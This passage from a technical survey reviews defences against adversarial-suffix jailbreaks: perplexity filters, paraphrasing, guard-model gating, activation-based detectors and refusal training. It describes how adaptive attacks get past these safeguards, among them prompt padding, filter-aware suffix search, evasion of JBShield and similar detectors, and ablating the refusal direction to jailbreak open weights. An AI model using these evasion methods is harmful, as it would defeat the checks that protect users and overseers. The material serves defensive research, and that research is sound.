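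Human review avoids wrongly blocking prompts, but it is slow. At 30 seconds each, the 10,000 alarms from a 1% false alarm rate would take about 83 hours to read. Jain and colleagues also suggest using alarms to help identify malicious users. This makes better use of a weak signal, because an account that triggers the filter fifty times in an hour is more suspicious than one that triggers it once. However, accounts that mostly send code would also trigger many alarms for innocent reasons.

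Paraphrasing has another model reword the prompt before the protected model answers. The paraphraser usually keeps the request and drops the gibberish suffix. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for the same requests without a suffix. On Alpaca-7B, which complied with 95% of plain harmful requests, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. Paraphrasing mainly removes the effect of the suffix, so it protects only a model that would have refused the plain request.

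Rewording every prompt lowered performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco, perhaps partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. If the operator reworded only the 8.9% of prompts that the windowed filter flags, the average loss would be about 1%. That estimate is optimistic, because the filter tends to flag code, formulas and unusual names, where exact wording matters most. Google's researchers saw no loss of quality when they reworded emails before summarising them, but expected some loss for complicated prompts. They also pointed out that rewording adds a delay, since it has to finish before the main model can start.

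A milder option is to split tokens into smaller pieces at random, which leaves the text unchanged. On Vicuna, one setting lowered GCG's success rate only to 52%. It also reduced the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 54.4% to 47.6% and raised its compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%.

Rewording does little against semantic jailbreaks, because it preserves their meaning. Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that makes seven reworded copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. The jailbreaks' average success rate across six models rose slightly, from 13.3% without the defence to 16.0% with it. Four of the models had refused every jailbreak without the defence, so the average mostly reflects the other two.

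A guard model can assess the request in a flagged prompt and clear harmless prompts that only look strange. It can run in parallel with the protected model, which limits the delay, but it also makes mistakes. In Google's tests, a general safety classifier flagged many benign emails. The researchers attribute this to its training on a different task.

### Using the filter as a gate for a guard model

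Running a guard model on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so an operator may want to run it only on prompts that a filter flags. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks with suffixes. They again chose benign prompts with about three times the perplexity of fluent attacks. The change-point detector scored every prompt, and only those above a threshold went to Llama Guard. The system treated a prompt as unsafe only if Llama Guard also classified it as unsafe.

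| | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on every prompt, precision / recall / F1 | 0.77 / 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.67 / 0.73 |
| Guard calls saved at the threshold with the best F1 | 22.3% | 16.7% |
| Guard calls saved at a higher threshold | 42.2% | 33.8% |
| Precision / recall / F1 at the higher threshold | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.65 / 0.73 |

The higher threshold saves the most calls of any threshold whose F1 still rounds to the best value. With Llama Guard 1, it skips 7,301 calls of 0.55 seconds each, which saves about 67 minutes out of 2.6 hours on one H100 GPU. Gates based on windowed perplexity saved 18.2% and 13.5%, and gates based on whole-prompt perplexity saved almost nothing. The benign prompts put both kinds of perplexity gate at a disadvantage, and they would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

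At the higher threshold, the gate lowered recall with Llama Guard 1 from 0.85 to 0.82, which means that it missed about 22 attacks the guard would have caught. That is about one missed attack for every 330 calls saved. F1 did not fall, because the gate also prevented about 45 of the guard's roughly 180 false alarms, so the missed attacks are not apparent from F1 alone. With Llama Guard 2, the gate missed about 14 such attacks. An attack that the gate misses reaches the protected model without a second check on the prompt, so only the model's own refusal can stop it unless the operator also checks answers. Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm one answer to a missed attack could do.

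The savings are modest because the gate has to catch fluent suffixes. Even at the higher threshold, it sent more than half of the benign prompts to the guard. A gate that only had to catch gibberish suffixes could send far fewer. In the million-prompt example, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would send only about 10,100 prompts to the guard, avoiding 99% of the guard calls. If the guard still caught 85% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of benign prompts, as Llama Guard 1 did on the full stream, the system would catch 82 attacks with about 110 false alarms. Precision would rise from under 1% to about 42%. This assumes that the guard's errors are unrelated to the filter's, which is doubtful for prompts in rare languages because both may handle them badly.

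Every attack in the gating test had a suffix, so the test does not measure what happens to harmful requests without one. These requests have about the same entropy as normal messages, so the gate would let many of them skip the guard, and probably some short semantic jailbreaks too. To keep the guard's protection against both, an operator has to run the guard on every prompt and give up the savings from gating.

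## Tests by attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter scores prompts can search for a suffix that both jailbreaks the model and gets a low score. When researchers tried this in 2023, the attack lost most of its effectiveness. By 2025, a filter that passes 99.9% of natural text reduced the success rate of a better search method by an average of only seven percentage points. In 2026, researchers ran the same kind of test on detectors that read a model's internal activations, and most failed almost completely.

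### Counting success and evasion together

An attack on a filtered model has to pass the filter and still obtain the harmful answer. Papers often report the two rates separately, but the important figure is how often both happen with the same prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, call this the evasion attack success rate and calculate it from the attack success rate (ASR) and the detector's true-positive rate (TPR):

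$$\mathrm{eASR} = \mathrm{ASR}\cdot(1-\mathrm{TPR})$$

Multiplying the rates assumes that success and evasion are independent. They may not be, because a prompt may pass the filter precisely because it has lost whatever made the attack work. Without that assumption, the two rates give only a range for the joint rate $J$:

$$\max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{TPR}) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(\mathrm{ASR},\ 1-\mathrm{TPR})$$

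If an attack succeeds half the time and the detector catches half the prompts, multiplying the success rate by the miss rate gives an estimate of 25% for prompts that both evade the detector and succeed, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

### The first adaptive test

Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG's objective and ran the search on 100 AdvBench requests, varying the term's weight. As the weight rose, the success rate soon fell below that of the same requests with no suffix. At a weight of 0.1, the highest they considered usable, almost every prompt passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attack worked about as well as sending the request alone.

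Shorter suffixes did better at the same weight:

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Passed 10-token windows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the two rates, so it relies on the independence assumption. A short suffix has fewer tokens to keep readable, and a 5-token suffix always shares its window with ordinary text. But five tokens are probably too few for the search to change the model's answer. The standard 20-token test therefore understated what even this early search could do.

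Jain and colleagues attribute the filter's success to the difficulty of searching over text. An attacker on an image classifier can slightly adjust thousands of pixel values, so they would expect the search to quickly find an image that both fools the classifier and evades a detector. GCG has to swap whole tokens, and it already needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

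They argue that the computation an attack requires is itself a defence, since a filter that multiplies it may make the attack impractical. They cite an image defence that nobody had broken, although two analyses suggested it was insecure and that attacking it merely took too much computation. They also consider robustness against an attacker with full access too strict a requirement for most purposes, because anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away without a suffix. The argument holds only as long as methods of searching for suffixes stay weak, and they left open whether better ones would appear.

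### Padding the prompt

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested defenses with an indisputable rule instead of harmful content: the model must never output the word "purple". They trained three 7-billion-parameter models to follow the rule and added a perplexity filter. Against GCG suffixes, this combined defense held on 100% of test prompts for all three models. Against an attack adapted to the filter, it held on 0%, 6.7% and 24.2%.

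The adapted attack put a repeated passage of simple, predictable prose in front of the request, which lowered the prompt's average nats per token without making the suffix more fluent. Almost all the resulting prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt in the test. In the earlier dilution example, putting 300 tokens averaging 0.5 nats before the 60-token request and 20-token suffix would lower the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 4, compared with 33 for the request alone.

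Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack. Their conclusion holds for a threshold on the whole prompt's average perplexity, but a filter that scores the prompt in windows would still find the gibberish. A long prompt with very low perplexity is also unusual, and one of the two checks in NVIDIA's toolkit looks for that combination.

An attack in the same study also defeated paraphrasing, which operators might otherwise use on flagged prompts. When the attack targeted both the paraphrasing model and the protected model, the defence worked on between 10% and 38% of prompts, down from nearly 100%.

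### Searches that keep the suffix fluent

To pass a windowed filter, an attacker has to make the suffix resemble ordinary text. Several later search methods do this by choosing among tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) tested four older attacks against a windowed perplexity filter. Three had a success rate of 0%, while COLD-Attack, which rewards fluency during its search, succeeded 26% of the time. The paper's own suffixes average about three tokens, compared with 20 for the older attacks, and the fluent ones never triggered the filter. This fits the finding of Jain and colleagues that shorter suffixes are harder to detect.

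Some defences can still block attacks that use fluent suffixes. SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in the prompt, cut COLD-Attack's success rate to 1%. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, a perplexity filter on the whole prompt barely reduced the success of fluent suffixes. But the paper reports that Llama Guard 3 blocked 52% to 56% of attacks when it judged the model's answers, whichever search method had produced the suffix. The paper also acknowledges that a filter that scored only the suffix could do somewhat better than the one it tested.

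This is consistent with the arithmetic of perplexity. The counting bound shows that an enormous number of suffixes can pass a perplexity limit, but the 2023 search could not find the ones that jailbreak the model.

### A common limit on unusual text

Attacks are hard to compare when they differ in both fluency and the amount of computation they use. Boreiko and colleagues address this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* by setting the same limits for every attack. A prompt counts as a jailbreak only if it obtains the harmful answer and every stretch of eight tokens in it stays below a fixed perplexity. They also count the floating-point operations each attack uses, including those of any helper models.

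The perplexity comes from a table of token pairs that they built from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts. They tried runs of up to six tokens, but pairs separated attacks from natural text best. They set the limit at 38,276, and 99.9% of eight-token windows of natural text fall within it. On a separate set of 27,630 instructions, 99.9% of whole prompts also passed.

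This limit exceeds Llama 2's vocabulary size of 32,000 tokens, so the counting bound doesn't rule out any suffix. The filter still stops ordinary GCG because the table can give unseen token pairs very low probabilities. If a token occurs a billion times and another token never follows it, the table gives that pair a probability of about one in a billion, and a few such pairs push a window over the limit.

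Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests, first unchanged and then adapted so that the search keeps only candidates that pass the filter. Two of the attacks, GCG and PRS, swap individual tokens. PRS places the request in a fixed template and changes a suffix at random, keeping changes that make the desired opening more likely, so it needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. The other three produce more readable text by design. The average success rates were:

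| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (genetic version) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9% for unchanged GCG with the filter, but its own figures for the ten models average 1%.)

A test with unchanged attacks would have suggested that the filter eliminates the two token-swapping attacks and that AutoDAN is the most dangerous of the five. With adapted attacks, the order reverses. PRS has the highest success rate for a given amount of computation, and GCG also beats the attacks designed for fluency. However, the computation count excludes the work that went into the ready-made prompts that PRS and AutoDAN start from.

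The filter's effect on adapted PRS varied a lot between models. It lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. The unchanged attack on Llama 3.1 8B already used more common token pairs, so adapting to the filter restricted the search less.

Prompts adapted on Llama-2-7B also worked on much larger models not used in the search. They worked least often on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained extensively for safety, and more often on Hermes 3, a version of the same base model fine-tuned without safety training.

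### What the filter costs the attacker

For the first 50 requests, Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to a windowed filter that uses Llama 2's own probabilities:

| Filter on Llama-2-7B | Success of adapted PRS | Median operations per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| N-gram perplexity | 62% | $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Windowed perplexity from Llama 2 | 62% | $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ |

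The filter based on Llama 2 made the attack take about seven times as much computation as with no filter, because the search had to run the model to score every candidate. It did not lower the attack's success rate more than the table of token pairs did. The comparison may somewhat favor the Llama 2 filter, because the researchers, to save computation, gave the attack on it only a tenth as many search steps.

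Jain and colleagues' argument implies that a sevenfold increase in the computation an attack needs is a real benefit. Boreiko and colleagues call it a false sense of security, because a filter can look strong in a study only because the researchers ran out of computing power. The total computation is small enough to favour the second view. An A100 GPU at its theoretical peak of about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would perform the $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations in less than 13 minutes. That might deter someone who is only curious, but not an attacker who wants a particular answer.

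The adapted suffixes remained unreadable. Adapting the attack to the n-gram filter lowered their median perplexity in the pair table from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. Their median window perplexity under Llama 2 was still 56,338, far above the Llama 2 filter's threshold of 5,000. A search that targets one statistic can therefore leave another very high. The two filters together might be harder to beat than either alone, but Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attack to one filter at a time.

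A stricter limit lowers the attack's success rate much further. When only 95% of natural text passed the filter, PRS succeeded against Llama-2-7B roughly 25% of the time at most. But that limit also flags 5% of natural text, so on a service where attacks are rare, most alarms would be false.

Even the permissive limit rejects many requests in some languages other than English. The filter rejected 0.3% of the 300 HarmBench requests in English, but after translation it rejected 69% of them in Finnish, 52% in Polish, 38% in French and 29% in German. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. The pair table was built from text that is officially English only. With this limit, attackers who adapt keep most of their success, and many people writing in other European languages could not use the service.

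### Why the 2023 and 2025 results differ

The search improved in two ways. First, Jain and colleagues had the search trade off readability against a second goal at every step. Boreiko and colleagues instead discarded candidates that failed the filter, so the search could optimize for the answer alone. Second, PRS was already a much stronger attack than GCG before this change.

The windowed filter of 2023 was also stricter, flagging 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average, compared with about 0.1% for the n-gram filter. The attackers' apparent progress may therefore come partly from a looser limit, and the drop to about 25% at the 95% setting supports this reading. Perplexity filters can still hinder an adapted attack, but mainly at thresholds that also reject many legitimate prompts.

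### Detectors that read activations

A detector that reads the model's internal activations doesn't depend on how the text looks, so a fluent suffix alone should not evade it. Zhang and colleagues tested four such detectors. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations at the end of a prompt resemble those that accompany a refusal. SaP learns a boundary around safe activations at one layer, and HSF applies a small classifier to the last layer. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known harmful prompts.

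For each detector, they added a term to GCG's objective that rewards a low score on that detector. The attacker in this test knows everything about the model and the detector. They used 200 benign prompts to set each threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, then tested on 500 benign and 500 attack prompts. The last row of the table is Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the replacement they propose. Each cell gives attack success, then detection, then the product of success and evasion.

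| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% / 4% / 78% | 90% / 0% / 90% |
| SaP | 62% / 0% / 62% | 92% / 0% / 92% |
| HSF | 67% / 28% / 48% | 90% / 0% / 90% |
| GradSafe | 57% / 12% / 50% | 81% / 0% / 81% |
| MTK | 72% / 76% / 17% | 88% / 85% / 13% |

HiddenDetect caught 83% of unadapted GCG prompts at the same false-positive rate. Its result here depends little on the independence assumption, since the possible range on Llama 2 is only 77% to 81%.

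These detectors did worse against adapted attacks than perplexity filters did in 2023, probably because evading them interferes less with the attack. Making a suffix readable enough to pass a perplexity filter restricts which tokens the search can use, which makes it harder to change the model's answer. A low HiddenDetect score means the model's activations look less like a refusal, which is what the attacker wants anyway.

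### The proposed replacement

MTK ranks 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the prompt being tested. It does this at every layer, recording one number for how high the nearest benign references rank. An outlier detector trained only on benign prompts then flags unusual sequences of these numbers. The idea is that a jailbreak looks malicious at some layers and benign at others.

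The detection rate under adaptive attack is 85% on Vicuna and 76% on Llama 2. If success and escape are not assumed to be independent, the share of attempts that both succeed and escape detection could range from 3% to 15% on Vicuna and from 0% to 24% on Llama 2.

Zhang and colleagues tried three adapted objectives on Llama 2, each with nine weights. The highest product of success rate and evasion rate was 19%. The tests may have used only about 21 prompts per setting, since 17 of the 18 detection rates for two of the objectives are multiples of 1/21 after rounding. If the 76% is 16 out of 21, the true rate could plausibly be between 53% and 92%.

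Ranks change in jumps, so a search cannot follow their gradient and has to use an approximation. The three objectives are such approximations, and a better one might produce stronger attacks. Jain and colleagues note that several image defences stalled attackers in the same way until someone modified the search. MTK's designers also ran these tests themselves, and *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that defences often do much worse once other researchers attack them.

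### The re-test of JBShield

JBShield computes two scores from a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its designers reported that adapted GCG attacks on Llama 3 8B never succeeded. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) repeated the test on the same model with 100 HarmBench requests and their own attacks. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was harmful and JBShield missed the prompt, so their success rate is the joint rate.

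The first attack weakened the model's refusal but was not designed to evade JBShield. It produced suffixes for 98 requests, and only six of them succeeded. JBShield raises an alarm only when its harmful-content score and its jailbreak score are both high, so the final attack also lowered the harmful-content score. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold on every prompt, but the attack succeeded with 53.4% of the suffixes it produced.

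The 53.4% success rate is calculated over the 88 requests for which the search found a suffix, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. An intermediate version that targeted only the harmful-content score succeeded with 50% of 94 suffixes, also 47 requests. The extra term against refusal therefore raised the reported percentage but not the number of successes.

Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind did not help. The attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% and did not fall steadily as the number of examples grew. JBShield can also alter the model's activations to steer it back towards refusal. With that stage included, the main attack still succeeded with 30.7% of its suffixes.

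Derya and Sunar propose a detector that measures how strongly the activations point in the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. It flags a prompt if the pattern of these 15 values differs from those of both ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. This makes evasion difficult because an attack has to disturb the pattern to defeat refusal, but restore it to look harmless. The detector caught all 164 suffixes from the attacks on JBShield at a 5% false-positive rate, and 81% of them at a 1% rate.

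Attacks adapted to the new detector succeeded on at most 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps. The researchers stopped each search after 600 steps, and the average search used more than 500. Many searches therefore reached that limit, so the 7% partly reflects how much computation the attack needs, as the 2023 result did. An attacker could also switch methods, since the detector caught only 58% of PAIR's readable prompts and 72% of AutoDAN's.

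### Attacking two detectors at once

Two studies of related attacks suggest that a second detector can help when the first one fails. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tests a prompt-injection detector that reads one layer of a small Qwen model. A suffix optimised against this detector cut its detection rate from 100% to 48% at a 5% false-positive rate. It barely affected a separate text classifier that the attacker had not targeted, whose rate went from 62.5% to 60%.

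*The Model's Tell* (2026) tests an attacker who targets both detectors. The attacker tries to make a model reveal its system prompt, and each detector, or probe, checks how the model responds internally to a fixed sentence about revealing it. When the defender used one probe and the attacker optimised against it, the probe caught only 8% of successful leaks, and 27.5% of all attempts leaked the prompt undetected. When the defender used two probes and the attacker targeted both, the probes caught 75.5% of successful leaks, and 5.9% of all attempts leaked the prompt undetected. These rates of undetected leaks don't rely on assuming that success and detection are independent, because the study calculates detection over successful leaks only.

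A perplexity filter and an activation detector might complement each other in the same way, since one detects unusual text and the other detects a weakened refusal. The studies of jailbreak detectors covered here tested attacks adapted to only one kind of signal at a time, so they don't show how much harder it would be to evade both.

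## Training the model to refuse

Refusal training is meant to keep a refusal the most likely answer even when a suffix follows the request. Ordinary refusal training in 2023 often failed at this, and researchers have traced the failure to how little of the model's behaviour it changed. Stronger methods have since reduced GCG's success rate on small open models to a few per cent, but they usually make the model refuse harmless requests about alarming topics more often.

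### Supervised examples and preference training

Developers usually train refusal in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair each harmful request $x$ with a refusal $r$ and adjust the model $\pi_\theta$ to minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)$, which makes that refusal more probable. In preference training, they use judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a separate reward model on these judgements, then trains the chat model to write answers that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$, such as a refusal, and a rejected one $y^-$, it minimises

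$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely or the harmful answer becomes less likely. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the model can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of its first token alone.

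### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mostly changed only the first few tokens of a model's answers. They describe an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, but would complete the answer with a probability of 1 if that token were already there. The whole answer has a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, so the model seems safe until something supplies the first token.

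Safety training could get most of its effect by changing the opening words of a model's answers. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. They then took base models, which have had no safety training, and wrote the opening words of the answer for them. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions on its own, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma-7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Qi and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models token by token along harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

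"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that models struggle to stop a harmful answer once it has begun because their training includes few examples of doing so. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for answers it writes itself, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never has a harmful answer to stop.

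GCG gets around refusal training by searching for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Someone running an open model can get the same effect without a search by writing the start of the answer themselves, which is called a prefilling attack. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

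To make refusal deeper, Qi and colleagues trained the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. With $h_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The second term trains the model to keep its original answers $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$. Training used $\alpha = 0.2$ and 256 harmful examples. Half the time $k$ was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

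| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. GCG still succeeded almost one time in five, while prefilling hardly worked any more, so refusal training's focus on the first few tokens explains only part of the model's vulnerability. GCG may still work because its suffix stays in the context throughout the answer and can keep affecting later tokens.

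*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard preference training still had this weakness. It measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, a staged curriculum suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. The curriculum also made the models more resistant to prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still represent harm internally deep into an answer. If one inserts the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, the activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless answers, and the separation is clearer the longer the answer is. The activations at the answer's own tokens give a much weaker signal. Deep into an answer, then, the representation of harm seems not to lead to a refusal.

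### Refusal as one direction in the activations

The main evidence for a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found one in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. To test whether refusal depends on it, they removed it from every activation $\mathbf{x}$:

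$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. The formula subtracts the part of the activation that points along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and leaves the rest alone. The models then answered harmful requests that they had nearly always refused. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

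The same subtraction can be applied to the weights, which permanently jailbreaks an open model without any suffix. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited models scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but consistently lost a few points on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

Arditi and colleagues appended one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions for a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. At the last token of the prompt, the activations pointed much less in the refusal direction and looked almost like those for harmless instructions. Random suffixes of the same length had no such effect. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This is direct evidence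 of how the suffix works, but the experiment covered only one adversarial suffix on one small model.

It also fits the finding about first tokens. The model predicts the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt, so weakening the refusal direction there should change how the answer begins.

According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. The same year, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful. This could resolve an apparent conflict between Arditi and colleagues' results and an earlier study they mention, in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harm.

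*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because the request is too vague. The directions differ, but steering the model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. If that holds in general, training that simply strengthens refusal will tend to increase both kinds of refusal.

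### Adversarial training on suffixes

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and teaches it to refuse them. Finding one adversarial suffix could take hours, so in 2023 Jain and colleagues used attack prompts that people had written instead. They fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B on ordinary instructions, but about 20% of the time they replaced the instruction with a harmful prompt and used a fixed apology as the target answer. GCG's success rate stayed at 96%. When they instead continued training Alpaca, a model already tuned to follow instructions, the rate was 95%.

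This is weak evidence about training on suffixes, because the training data contained none. The models also barely learned to refuse, and the better of the two still complied with 89% of harmful requests without a suffix. Jain and colleagues also tried to lower the probability of the harmful answers directly, but the model then repeated a single token in reply to almost everything.

Mazeika and colleagues made training on real suffixes practical in 2024 with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Generating a new GCG suffix takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 prompts with suffixes and improves those suffixes throughout training. At each of 500 training steps, it picks eight prompts, runs five GCG steps on each one's suffix against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the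 pool to keep the suffixes varied.

The update combines three losses. For a prompt $x_i$ with its suffix and the agreeing opening $t_i$ that GCG aims for, two of them are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

The first loss penalises the model for giving a high probability to the opening that agrees to the request. This penalty is 2.3 when the opening has a probability of 90% and 0.01 when it has a probability of 1%. The second loss rewards a fixed refusal, and the third is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Finding eight fresh suffixes for each step, 4,000 in total, would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

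GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. The improvement in robustness was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a Mistral chat model built on the same base scored 6.5.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models within a family were no harder to attack, at least from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The difficulty varied a lot between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

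### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

Searching for long suffixes takes more memory and time, so it would help if training on short ones were enough. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that a model needs training only on suffixes of length $\Theta(\sqrt{M})$ to resist suffixes of length $\Theta(M)$, where $\Theta(M)$ means within constant factors of $M$.

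Their proof concerns a much simpler model. A single layer of linear attention receives $N$ examples, each a vector of dimension $d$ with a number attached, and has to predict the number for a new vector. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift each of their vectors by a limited distance. These shifted examples play the part of the suffix. If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ of them and then faces $M_{\text{test}}$, its expected error under attack satisfies

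$$\text{error} \;\le\; C_1 d + C_2\,\frac{d^2}{N} + C_3 N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

Here $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are unspecified constants. Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, through the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the length of the training suffix keeps the term the same.

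The bound assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt and that the permitted shifts grow with $\sqrt{d}$. It is an upper limit on the error, so the true error could depend on length differently. Because its constants are unknown, the bound also can't show how many tokens a real model needs.

Fu and colleagues therefore tested the idea on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on GCG suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens. The correlation between GCG's success rate and the ratio was above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. This training took 13.8 hours for Vicuna-7B, compared with 20.4 hours for training on 50-token suffixes.

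The match with the theory was weaker for other attacks. For BEAST and another search called GCQ, the correlation was significant on only some of the models. For AutoDAN, which writes fluent suffixes one token at a time, there was usually no correlation because the training had already brought its success rate close to zero. Models trained on gibberish mostly learned to refuse prompts with AutoDAN's suffixes, whereas a perplexity filter tuned on gibberish misses these suffixes because they look like normal text.

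Training on suffixes carried over less well to semantic jailbreaks. Training on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 84% to 42%. With 50-token suffixes the rate was 55%, so longer suffixes did not help further. The success rate of DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional scenes, fell from 76% to zero. Training made the models somewhat less useful, but a judge model still rated their answers above those of an older OpenAI model in about half or more of blind comparisons.

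### Adversarial training on internal representations

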